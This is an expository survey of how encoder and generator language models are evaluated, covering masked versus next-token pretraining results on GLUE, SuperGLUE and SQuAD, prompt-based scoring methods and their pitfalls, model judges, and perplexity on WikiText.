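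In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on English web text. Some were trained to fill in blanks (masked training), some to predict the next token, and some to do one after the other. The team fine-tuned each model on each task with six learning rates and five random seeds, more than 15,000 runs in all. Every model could attend in both directions during fine-tuning, including those pretrained only from left to right, so the experiment tests the direction of pretraining.

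At a billion parameters, the model pretrained with masking outscored the one pretrained on next-token prediction by 12.5 points on MNLI, 9.4 on SQuAD and 17.0 on SQuAD 2.0, but by only 0.4 on SST-2. The larger gaps probably overstate the value of masked pretraining. Fine-tuning lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, enough to cover about 8% of MNLI's training set and a little over a third of SQuAD's. During those steps, the next-token models also had to adapt to using the words to the right of each position. The largest of them scored 71.9 on MNLI, below the 75.5 of a model with 610 million parameters. It seems unlikely that the larger model learned less from the same text, so it probably adapted badly.

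*BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in small versions of the generators Gemma3 and Qwen3. Switching to two-directional attention only for fine-tuning lowered scores on XNLI, a multilingual relative of MNLI, but improved document search. Adding a phase of masked training before fine-tuning raised scores on every kind of task, including XNLI, where Gemma gained 0.8 points and Qwen gained 2.7.

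Results differ on how well such a conversion works. Weller and colleagues gave their generators another 50 billion tokens of masked training, but their MNLI scores hardly changed. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about 52 billion tokens and raised a 610-million-parameter generator's MNLI score from 75.5 to 84.0, slightly above the 83.3 of a model that had done masked training throughout. On SQuAD, the converted generator scored 78.1, slightly below the other model's 79.0.

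Weller and colleagues suggest that the other team's result depends on its small amount of data. A generator learns from every token and an encoder only from the masked ones, so the generator gets ahead early. Scores from the 610-million-parameter models support this. After 5,000 steps, the generator scored 52.3 on SQuAD and the encoder 33.8, but by 20,000 steps the encoder led by 73.1 to 66.7. The ratio of new to earlier training data may matter just as much. Fifty billion tokens is half of what the generators in one study had already been trained on, and a fortieth of what those in the other had. Next-token training can also help a finished encoder. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) added a period of it while adapting encoders to medical text, and gained 0.3 to 0.8 points on English tasks and somewhat more on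 French ones.

The most recent comparison kept the generators reading from left to right during fine-tuning. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) mainly studied vectors for whole sentences, but they also fine-tuned their matched models on MNLI, SQuAD and three other tasks. The models had half a billion or a billion parameters and were trained on only 10 or 20 billion tokens. The encoders and generators also differed in some layer details, so they were less closely matched than those of Weller and colleagues. The table gives English results for models of equal size within each study, and the BERT results are for a version trained without next-sentence prediction.

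| Study and size | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, generator | SQuAD, encoder | SQuAD, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues, 110 million | 83.9 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 77.8 |
| Weller and colleagues, 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 1 billion | 84.4 | 71.9 | 79.9 | 70.5 |
| Okada and colleagues, 1 billion | 82.1 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 68.3 |

The encoder scores higher than the generator in every comparison. Scores from different rows are not comparable, because the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning differ so much. The short fine-tuning runs probably explain why a billion-parameter encoder from 2025 did worse on SQuAD than BERT had in 2018. The gaps within a row are more informative. Left-to-right generators trailed the encoder by far more on SQuAD than on MNLI: 10.1 points against 1.8 in one study, and 18.9 against 6.7 in another.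 When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had the generator process text in both directions, the SQuAD gap was smaller than the MNLI gap at a billion parameters, though not in their smaller models. This fits the idea that the span head puts generators at a particular disadvantage, but the BiLSTM experiment is a cleaner test.

### Generators that catch up

With enough pretraining, a generator that reads only from left to right can outscore an encoder. Okada and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing generator of about a billion parameters that had trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, 500 times as many as their own models of that size. It scored 87.6 on MNLI and 88.6 on SQuAD, better than their encoder on both. On a Japanese version of SQuAD, however, the encoder led 75.2 to 73.2 despite training on far less text.

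An encoder trained on more text would presumably have improved as well, but only up to a point. *UltraBERT* (2026) trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens and found that their performance on later tasks levelled off long before training ended.

Large generators can also do very well on GLUE. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) added task heads to two of Google's Gemma 2 generators and let the models attend in both directions during fine-tuning, with no masked training before fine-tuning. The 9-billion-parameter version averaged 90.9 on GLUE without WNLI, compared with 85.3 for the larger BERT and 90.5 for a 6.5-billion-parameter T5, an older Google model that includes an encoder.

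The same team measured how much left-to-right attention lowers scores. When the head used only the last token, the loss was 0.5 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for one with 2 billion. When the head averaged the vectors of all tokens, the losses grew to 3.4 and 4.9 points, as one would expect, because the average includes early tokens whose vectors reflect almost none of the text. Left-to-right attention is therefore a minor problem for large models on GLUE if the head is suitable. The experiment did not include SQuAD, where the head has to use the vectors of individual words.

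These results only partly answer the doubt about GPT-2, because the generators had to be much larger or train on much more text to catch up. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 91.1 on MNLI, about the same as Weller and colleagues' encoder, which has a fifth of the parameters. In *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (2025), a fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's large chat models, only matched RoBERTa, an improved BERT from 2019, on a humour-classification task. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters produced better representations for SuperGLUE once they also had an encoder.

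The fine-tuning evidence gives mixed support to the complaint that GLUE and SQuAD suit generators badly. Generators do worse than encoders of the same size with the same training, but the gap is modest on most GLUE tasks, and a large generator can close it. The complaint has stronger support on SQuAD, but that support depends on the span head, which a generator doesn't need.

### Human scores and SuperGLUE

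Encoders soon faced a different problem, as their scores left little room for improvement on the tests. When BERT appeared in October 2018, its official GLUE score was 80.5 and GPT's was 72.8. By early July 2019, the best system had reached 88.4, according to the SuperGLUE paper by Wang and colleagues. That was higher than the human score of 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman had measured, and the system outscored people on four of the nine tasks.

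This did not make it a better reader than people, because a model can have a high average score and still be very weak on some tasks. The best RTE score was still nearly eight points below the human score. On GLUE's diagnostic questions, systems had reached only 42, while people scored 80.

BERT immediately passed the human score on SQuAD 1.1. An ensemble of seven BERT models reached an F1 of 93.2, compared with the leaderboard's human score of 91.2. The original SQuAD paper had reported a human score of only 86.8. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 83.1, below the human score of 89.5. Human scores on SQuAD measure agreement between annotators, so they are not a true ceiling. A model trained on the annotators' answers may match them more often than another person would.

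Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer suitable for measuring progress. They asked other researchers to propose harder tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They tested a BERT-based model and people on the promising ones, and dropped tasks that were too easy for the model or too hard for people without long training. They kept eight, including RTE and a new version of the pronoun puzzles behind WNLI.

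| Task | What the model has to do | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 9,427 |
| CB | decide whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open | 250 |
| COPA | choose the more plausible of two causes or effects | 400 |
| MultiRC | mark each proposed answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | 5,100 |
| ReCoRD | fill a gap in a statement with a name from a news article | 101,000 |
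| RTE | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 |
| WiC | decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 6,000 |
| WSC | decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 554 |

In one COPA question, for example, a model is given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose the more likely cause, that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Answering such questions takes some knowledge of the world, and with only 400 training examples, a model has to learn most of it in pretraining.

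SuperGLUE was a response to high scores on GLUE, and it did not address the complaint about coverage. It uses longer texts and more kinds of question than GLUE, but it still does not ask a model to write anything of its own. This was partly deliberate. Wang and colleagues wanted automatic scores that agree with human judgement, and they point out that the usual automatic scores for generated text often do not. They also wanted simple input and output formats, so that researchers would not build a complicated system for each task.

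Models also took less than two years to pass the human estimate on SuperGLUE. In January 2021, Microsoft researchers reported that a single DeBERTa model had averaged 89.9, just above the human estimate of 89.8. DeBERTa is an encoder, so the kind of model that suits these tests had again closed the gap. Converted generators have since reached similar levels. On development data for seven of the eight tasks, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model of Suganthan and colleagues averaged 90.8. Their 2-billion-parameter model averaged only 85.9, mostly because it did badly on the pronoun puzzles.

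### A score after task training

Fine-tuning experiments are most useful to someone who wants a model for one narrow job. A company that needs to sort film reviews into positive and negative can train a model on labelled examples, and an encoder is often the best choice. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, with prompted versions of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The encoders did as well or better on SST-2 and three other classification datasets, and they were faster and cheaper to run. Only the encoders had trained on the labelled reviews, so this result does not mean that BERT understands film reviews better than Claude.

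People who use a generator as an assistant normally use one that hasn't been fine-tuned on these tasks. They couldn't talk to the Gemma model that averaged 90.9 on GLUE, because it reads in both directions and has a classifier in place of its next-token output. Its score shows that pretraining gave the original Gemma a good basis for learning these tasks from thousands of examples, but not whether the original would choose the right label when a user simply asks for it.

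A poor fine-tuned score can also mislead by understating a generator's ability. The left-to-right version of BERT scored ten points lower on SQuAD, largely because its output layer had to classify each word as a possible start or end of the answer without using the words that followed. When a user asks a generator about a passage, the model processes the whole passage before it answers.

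## GLUE and SQuAD given to a generator as prompts

A model trained on GLUE and SQuAD can write its answers as text, without a task head, and score almost as well as it would with one. Google's T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder, handles every task this way. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives an MNLI example with the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." T5 reads a short prefix that names the task, followed by both sentences, and is trained to write the word "entailment".

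Most of the similarity scores in STS-B are multiples of 0.2, so the T5 team rounded all of them to the nearest multiple and wrote them as text, turning 2.57 into "2.6". This makes STS-B a choice between 21 labels, the multiples of 0.2 from 1 to 5. In the pronoun puzzles, T5 writes the noun that the pronoun stands for, and in SQuAD it writes the answer token by token. On tasks with a fixed list of labels, any other output counts as wrong. The team gives the example of "hamburger" as the answer to an MNLI question, but they never saw a trained model produce such an output.

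A T5 model with about 220 million parameters scored 84.2 on MNLI and had an exact match of 80.9 on SQuAD. The smaller BERT model, which used task-specific output layers, scored 84.4 and 80.8. The comparison is loose, because T5 was twice as large and had a quarter of the pretraining, but it suggests that generating the answer as text doesn't lower scores much. T5 had also trained on the labelled examples, so it had learned to produce the words that the scoring program accepted, and changing the wording of the prefix made little difference. A generator given the task only in a prompt has had no such training, and its score depends partly on how researchers turn its output into an answer.

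### Comparing the probabilities of the labels

One common method is the one that Brown and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions, which compares how probable the model finds each option. For MNLI, the prompt contains the two sentences about pigeons and ends with "Answer:", and a program looks up the probability that the next word is "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". If a label consists of several tokens, the program adds up their logarithms:

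log P(label | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the label).

The model writes nothing, so it cannot give an answer outside the list.

A model can still put most of its probability on words outside the list of labels. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 40%, "True" 15%, "neutral" 3%, "entailment" 2% and "contradiction" 1%. It strongly favours words that mean the hypothesis follows, but the program records "neutral" because it compares only the listed labels. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem with a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one, because more of the probability goes to the usual names for the same country.

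To correct this, they divide each label's probability by its probability after a short, neutral text, such as "Answer:" alone. If "neutral" has a probability of 1% after that text and the other two labels have 0.2% each, the ratios are 10 for "entailment", 5 for "contradiction" and 3 for "neutral", so the model's answer becomes "entailment", which is correct.

On SST-2, the film-review task, this raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 54.5% to 80.0%, without any change to the model. The usual method had failed to measure most of its ability to recognise a positive review. Results on inference tasks were less impressive. The largest GPT-3 rose from 56.0% to 64.3% on RTE, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from 55.2% to 48.7%. On CB, the largest model gained 1.8 points, which is one more correct answer out of 56.

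Competition between wordings also matters less when the model is confident. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition cannot change the answer if the total probability of everything off the list is smaller than the gap between the two most probable labels. For example, with "entailment" at 60%, "neutral" at 20% and unlisted words at 15%, "neutral" would lose even if all the unlisted words meant "neutral". As the title says, raising the probability of the listed answers does not always improve the score.

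A label can also be probable for reasons unrelated to the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 models a few solved examples from SST-2 and then a new sentence to classify. Changing only the order of four examples could move the accuracy of a model with 2.7 billion parameters from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat the labels most frequent in the prompt or closest to its end. After three positive examples and then a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of the sentences as negative, although half were positive. It was also biased toward common words, and when sorting a balanced set of texts by topic, it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

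With one of their prompts, the model could tell positive from negative reviews quite well, but it was so biased towards "Positive" that the ordinary cut-off of 50% produced many mistakes. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. Finding the best cut-off requires labelled examples, so the team instead estimated the bias by replacing the review with "N/A". In one case the model then gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%, although there was nothing to judge. The team divided the probabilities for real reviews by these. A review with 60% for "Positive" then gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for that label and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the answer changes to "Negative". This correction raised average accuracy by as much as 30 points. A fine-tuned encoder rarely needs it, because training also adjusts the balance between labels.

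More recent models are still sensitive to the examples in the prompt. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) compared label probabilities on MNLI and QNLI for five open, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When the prompt contained one solved example, its label had a significant effect on most of the models, and an example of entailment worked best. A few examples that covered all the labels worked as well as or better than a larger number. Simple prompts also matched or beat more elaborate methods from earlier studies. The models are small, so these results don't establish how much the leading models of 2026 depend on such choices.

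Many researchers list the options as A, B and C and compare the probabilities of the letters instead of the label words. Any probability the model gives to "Yes" then no longer puts "entailment" at a disadvantage to the other labels. However, the model has to link each letter to its option, which some base models fail to do.

### Extracting a label from generated text

The other common method is to let the model write a reply and have a program search it for a label. Researchers often have to use this method because many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal token probabilities. The method is also closer to ordinary use, since people read what a model writes.

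The program may misread the reply. A model might answer the pigeon question with "This is not a contradiction, because hating pigeons entails animosity towards them." A program that takes the first label it finds would record "contradiction", and one that looks for the exact word "entailment" would find nothing. A base model might write another pair of sentences instead of answering. In each case the score falls for a reason that has little to do with inference. Readers who have neither the program's rule nor the original replies can't tell a wrong answer from a right one in the wrong format. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, warn that a rule written for one model's style can favour models that write the same way. The team maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running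 such tests.

Current models seldom fail to give a label. *NEPSEE* (2026) asked five of them to label the sentiment of Nepali sentences and counted a missing label or "don't know" as an error. This happened on 0.6% of the sentences with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and on 3.3% with the largest Qwen3.5 model. Such rates matter little when one model is far ahead, but a few percent of missing labels could easily decide a comparison as close as this one. The best fine-tuned encoder had an F1 of 0.877, and Claude's was only 0.019 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

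### What prompted generators have scored

GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE show how much a generator's score can depend on the kind of task. Brown and colleagues put 32 solved examples in each prompt, whereas the larger BERT model had been trained on the full training sets, about 125,000 examples in all. The table gives F1 for MultiRC and ReCoRD and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Larger BERT, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
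|---|---|---|
| COPA: choose a cause or effect | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| ReCoRD: fill a gap with a name | 72.0 | 91.1 |
| WSC: decide what a pronoun refers to | 64.6 | 80.1 |
| MultiRC: judge proposed answers | 70.0 | 75.4 |
| BoolQ: answer yes or no | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| RTE: decide whether a sentence follows | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| CB: decide whether a text supports a claim | 83.6 | 75.6 |
| WiC: compare a word's meaning in two sentences | 69.6 | 49.4 |
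| SuperGLUE average | 69.0 | 71.8 |

GPT-3 scored far below the best fine-tuned systems of the time, which averaged 89.0, but it needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat the fine-tuned BERT on average. On WiC it did no better than guessing, even after the team tried several wordings of the prompt. They suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, since its results on RTE and CB were not strong either.

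The answer format may also have affected the scores. GPT-3's two largest leads are on COPA and ReCoRD, where the answers are ordinary pieces of text. For the COPA question about the shadow on the grass, a program can compare how well "the sun was rising" and "the grass was cut" continue the sentence, which is close to what the model does in pretraining. The answer to a WiC question is a verdict on two sentences, and such verdicts rarely appear in ordinary writing. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether GPT-3 is weak at comparing sentences or was hindered by the format. BERT was also at a disadvantage on COPA because it had only 400 training examples.

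On SQuAD 2.0, GPT-3 scored an F1 of 59.5 with no solved examples, 65.4 with one and 69.8 with several. A program that always abstains gets 48.9 on the official test set, and the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 93.0. The solved examples added ten points without changing the model, probably in part by showing how short an answer should be and when to give none. GPT-3 did much better on CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage and allows free-form answers. It scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with them, the latter within three points of the human score. We would expect this difference if the format of SQuAD 2.0 were part of the problem, although CoQA differs from it in other ways too.

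In *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the 31 January 2023 version of ChatGPT on GLUE. They had ChatGPT suggest prompts for each task and chose one. For MNLI, the prompt gave the premise and asked whether the hypothesis was "entailed or contradicted or neutral". With no solved examples, ChatGPT averaged 78.7 across the GLUE tasks, excluding WNLI. The smaller version of BERT averaged 79.2 and the larger version of RoBERTa averaged 87.8, both after fine-tuning on each task.

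ChatGPT beat the smaller BERT on RTE by 88 to 70 but lost on MRPC by 66 to 90. It recognised 88% of MRPC's paraphrases but only 44% of the pairs with different meanings. In two reported failures, both sentences described a rise or fall in some value but gave different figures, and ChatGPT accepted them as equivalent. The prompt asked whether the sentences had the same semantics, without specifying how strict to be. BERT could learn from 3,700 examples how closely MRPC's annotators required the meanings to match.

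Better prompts supplied some of this information. Five solved examples raised ChatGPT's MRPC accuracy to 76 and its GLUE average to 83.8. When the examples also spelled out the reasoning, the two scores rose to 82 and 86.2. In total, changing the prompt raised the GLUE average by 7.5 points, nearly as much as the 8.6-point gap between the smaller BERT and the larger RoBERTa.

These results rest on only 25 questions for each label. On one part of MNLI, ChatGPT scored 89.3 and the smaller BERT 82.7, a difference of five answers out of 75, which chance could easily explain. The gaps on RTE and MRPC are more convincing, though their exact size is uncertain.

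Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six base models from the Llama and Mistral families, with up to 405 billion parameters, on about 10,000 MNLI questions and four other inference tests. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on MNLI. One example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at about ten. Larger models scored clearly higher than smaller ones from the same family, so prompted MNLI could still separate models of that generation. The researchers also trained two models and looked for test questions in the training data. They found overlaps, probably because MNLI takes its premises from public texts, but no sign that these had raised the scores.

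The largest model's remaining errors are weak evidence of how well it draws inferences. The team examined 40 of them and found some ambiguity in every one. On one item, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same "wrong" label as the model. On another, the model agreed with most of the 100 people but not with MNLI's official label. At high scores, MNLI partly measures how often a model guesses the reading the original annotators preferred.

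Studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that the result depends on the task. *ltzGLUE* (2026), a version of GLUE in Luxembourgish, reports that fine-tuned encoders beat prompted models on tasks with a complex structure. The prompted models did about as well on a few simpler tasks, including topic classification and inference, but their answers varied with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next. Luxembourgish is hard for generators because they are trained on much less of it than of English.

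In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025), models had to decide whether a passage contained the information needed to answer a question. On questions from SQuAD 2.0, prompted GPT-4o scored 95.5% and a fine-tuned encoder scored 90.2%. This shows that a generator can handle the unanswerable questions well without training on them. It doesn't show how much of GPT-3's low SQuAD score came from the format, because the models didn't have to give the answers and GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-3.

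### Correct answers that SQuAD marks wrong

Suppose a SQuAD question asks which team won a football game, and the reference answer is "Denver Broncos". A generator writes "The Denver Broncos won the game." Normalisation removes capitals, punctuation and articles, which leaves "denver broncos won game". The answer is right, but exact match is 0, and F1 is only 0.67 because precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. An encoder whose head selects "Denver Broncos" in the passage scores 1 on both metrics.

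F1 falls further as the reply gets longer. If an answer has m words after normalisation and contains all k words of the reference, its F1 is 2k / (k + m). A helpful reply of 20 words that includes "Denver Broncos" would get 4 / 22, or 0.18. F1 also measures word overlap, not meaning. The reply "Not the Denver Broncos" has three words after normalisation and an F1 of 0.8, which is higher than the correct sentence's score.

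How well exact match and F1 work for generators depends on how the models phrase their answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight generators on four datasets that, like SQuAD, supply a passage and use these two metrics. Two of the researchers judged 1,288 answers by hand. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.22 with exact match and 0.40 with F1, counting an F1 of at least 0.5 as correct. The researchers also used a language model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, as a judge. It was given the question, the passage, the reference answer and the answer to be judged, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ones.

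Exact match can also rank models in the wrong order. On Quoref, a dataset about what names and pronouns refer to, four of the eight generators scored as follows.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Correct according to the Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 76.9 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.2 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 45.5 | 62.3 | 87.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.9 | 31.1 | 81.2 |

Mixtral scores far below Gemma on exact match but slightly above it when the judge model grades the answers. Qwen 2 also moves ahead of Gemma under the judge. The judge belongs to the same family as Qwen 2 and might favor it, but judges from the Llama and Mistral families also rank Qwen 2 above Gemma.

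The study probably makes exact match look worse than it would with a better prompt. The models had instructions to reason before answering, which encourages long replies. Asking for the shortest possible answer would presumably have raised the scores. None of the four datasets is SQuAD, and only one person judged each answer.

Traditional word-overlap scores did better in another 2025 study, *CUS-QA*, where their correlation with human judgement was above 0.85 for comparisons of whole systems on questions about text. Many of the answers were names, which leave little room for rewording. Errors on single answers also tend to cancel out in an average, unless one system always writes full sentences and another writes single words, as Mixtral's score on Quoref illustrates. For single answers, the best results again came from model judges, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8.

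Model judges seem to work for newer generators too. *ListQA* (2026) tested a judge on lists of answers written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. F1 scores based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.965 with those based on human verdicts, though the judge was slightly stricter than people. Judging is fairly easy in such tests because the judge can compare each answer with a reference. Even so, the judge used by Ho and colleagues was unreliable on questions about people's occupations, where its verdicts correlated at only 0.35 with human judgement. For example, it accepted "hip hop artist" where the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician".

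### The Key Problem and the choice of prompt

Biderman and colleagues attribute these difficulties to what they call the Key Problem. The same idea can be put in many different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two texts mean the same thing are the language models that researchers want to test. Label probabilities avoid the problem by limiting the model to a fixed list of answers, and exact match avoids it by requiring certain words. Using a model as the judge addresses the problem directly, but the score then depends on the judge's ability. People can judge the answers instead, but this is slow and expensive, and people make mistakes too.

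Fine-tuning hid the Key Problem in GLUE and SQuAD, because a model with a task head could only return a label, a number or a piece of the passage. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers now use many benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, in ways they weren't designed for, to test models that have not trained on the tasks and can write any text. It is unclear how valid the scores are for such models. The original papers also don't specify a prompt, so every team has to write its own or copy someone else's.

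To see how much the prompt matters, the team ran five base models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC (school science) and MMLU (57 subjects). In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question, and a program compares the probabilities of the answers' full text. In the "letter" style, the prompt also lists the options, and the program compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. In the "hybrid" style, the prompt lists the options, but the program compares the probabilities of their full text. The scores are accuracies with no solved examples in the prompt, and guessing gives about 25%.

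| Model | ARC, cloze | ARC, letter | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |

On ARC, switching from the cloze style to the letter style raises Mixtral's score by almost 25 points and lowers Falcon's by 14. Mistral leads GPT-NeoX by 12 points in one style and by 46 in the other. Comparing a cloze score from one paper with a letter score from another can therefore be very misleading.

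The researchers also say that the choice of prompt affects the ranking of models, but their table is weak evidence for this. Only GPT-NeoX and Falcon change places, only on ARC, and the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The order on MMLU stays the same. The paper cites better evidence from Fourrier and colleagues, who ran MMLU with three independent programs that supposedly carried out the same test and found widely different scores and a different order of models.

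GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% on an easier set of ARC questions in the cloze style, but only 26.5% in the letter style. Its outputs suggested that it had failed to follow the letter format. Biderman and colleagues point out that if the letter style had been standard when the model appeared, its developers might have concluded that their training data was worthless.

Fixing and publishing the prompt solves part of this. The team's evaluation program has a default set-up for each task, with a prompt, a scoring method and a version number, so that other researchers can repeat a test exactly. The team recommends using the same prompt for all models, without tuning it to any of them, and publishing the models' outputs along with the scores. A prompted MNLI score produced this way can be useful for a narrow purpose, such as checking whether a new version of a model has become worse at inference.

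MNLI can also help developers follow a model's progress during training, if the model is large enough. Madaan and colleagues trained two models and measured how steadily their MNLI accuracy rose, on a scale where 1 means it never fell between checks. The model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.77, but the one with 8 billion scored only 0.34, so its accuracy was too erratic for comparing versions saved shortly after one another.

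Comparisons between models from different developers need more than a fixed prompt. Repeating the letter test with the same prompt would have given GPT-NeoX the same misleading score every time. Developers can also tune their models to a well-known prompt, and Biderman and colleagues report that some fine-tuned models to fit the exact format of a popular public leaderboard. Running each task with several prompts and publishing all the scores, as many papers from the BigScience research project did, at least shows when a model's result depends on the wording.

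## Measuring the prediction of held-out text with WikiText

Researchers can test a generative model without a prompt or a list of labels by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text that it did not train on. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and average the results into one score, called perplexity. WikiText, a 2016 collection of Wikipedia articles, became a standard text for this test, and Shoeybi and colleagues used it to test their GPT-2-style models.

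### How perplexity works

By the chain rule of probability, a generator's probabilities for the successive tokens of a text multiply into the probability of the whole text. Suppose a model gives the four words of "my dog is hairy" probabilities of 0.05, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.004. The product is one in a million. A long text gets a lower probability than a short one even if the model predicts both equally well, so the score has to be an average per token. Programs also use logarithms, because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store. For the 60 test articles of WikiText, even a good model's probability begins with about 250,000 zeros after the decimal point. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm:

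perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, ..., xᵢ₋₁)).

For the sentence about the dog, the average is 3.45 and the perplexity is 31.6. A model that chose among 32 equally probable words at every step would have about the same perplexity. Perplexity is 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty and 50,257 for an untrained model that gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability.

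The score depends on how wrong a model is. If the model had given "hairy" a probability of 0.00004 instead of 0.004, the sentence's perplexity would have risen from 31.6 to 100. A test that counted only correct guesses would score both cases the same, since "hairy" was probably not the word the model rated most likely in either.

This measure suits a generative model because pretraining lowers the same average on the training text, so the test checks whether the model can do on new text what it was trained to do. It needs no task head and no annotators whose habits a model could learn. Encoders don't assign a probability to a text in this way, and Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* calls perplexity "not well defined" for models like BERT.

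### Wikipedia articles in two collections

Merity, Xiong and colleagues created WikiText in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) because they found the existing test texts unrealistic. The most common was a version of the Penn Treebank with no capitals or punctuation and with every number replaced by the letter N. The One Billion Word Benchmark was much larger, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not use context from earlier in a document.

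The team took the 28,595 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". They set aside 60 for testing and 60 for checking progress during training. WikiText-103 uses all the remaining articles for training, while WikiText-2 uses only 600 of them.

| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Test tokens | 82,431 | 245,569 | 245,569 |
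| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of tokens replaced by a marker for unknown words | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Tokens here are whole words and punctuation marks. The marker for unknown words replaces any word that occurs fewer than three times in the collection. Many more words fall below that limit in the smaller collection, so the two versions of the test text differ slightly, although both come from the same 60 articles.

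### Words, subword tokens and bytes

A perplexity depends on the unit over which the program averages. WikiText's test text has 245,566 original tokens by the count of Shoeybi and colleagues, three fewer than in the table. Their model split some words into pieces, as GPT-2 does, and so had to predict 270,329 subword tokens. The team added up the negative logarithms for all of these, but divided the sum by the number of original tokens. This gave their largest model a perplexity of 10.81. The sum must have been

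245,566 × ln 10.81 ≈ 584,600,

and dividing it by 270,329 gives 2.16, or a perplexity of 8.69 per subword token. The predictions are the same, but one figure is about 20% lower than the other. In general,

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(number of tokens / number of words).

The team was right to report 10.81, because earlier results on WikiText were also calculated per original token. The unit also matters for comparisons within their paper. They report a perplexity of 9.27 for the same model on text held out from its own training data, presumably per subword token. Measured in the same unit, Wikipedia was slightly easier to predict than this held-out text, even though 10.81 is higher than 9.27.

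The unit can also change which of two models looks better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) tested 18 models on WikiText-2 and converted the scores to perplexity per Llama 3 token. The table shows two pairs of models whose order reverses after the conversion.

| Model | Tokens in the test text | Perplexity per own token | Perplexity per Llama 3 token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |
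| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
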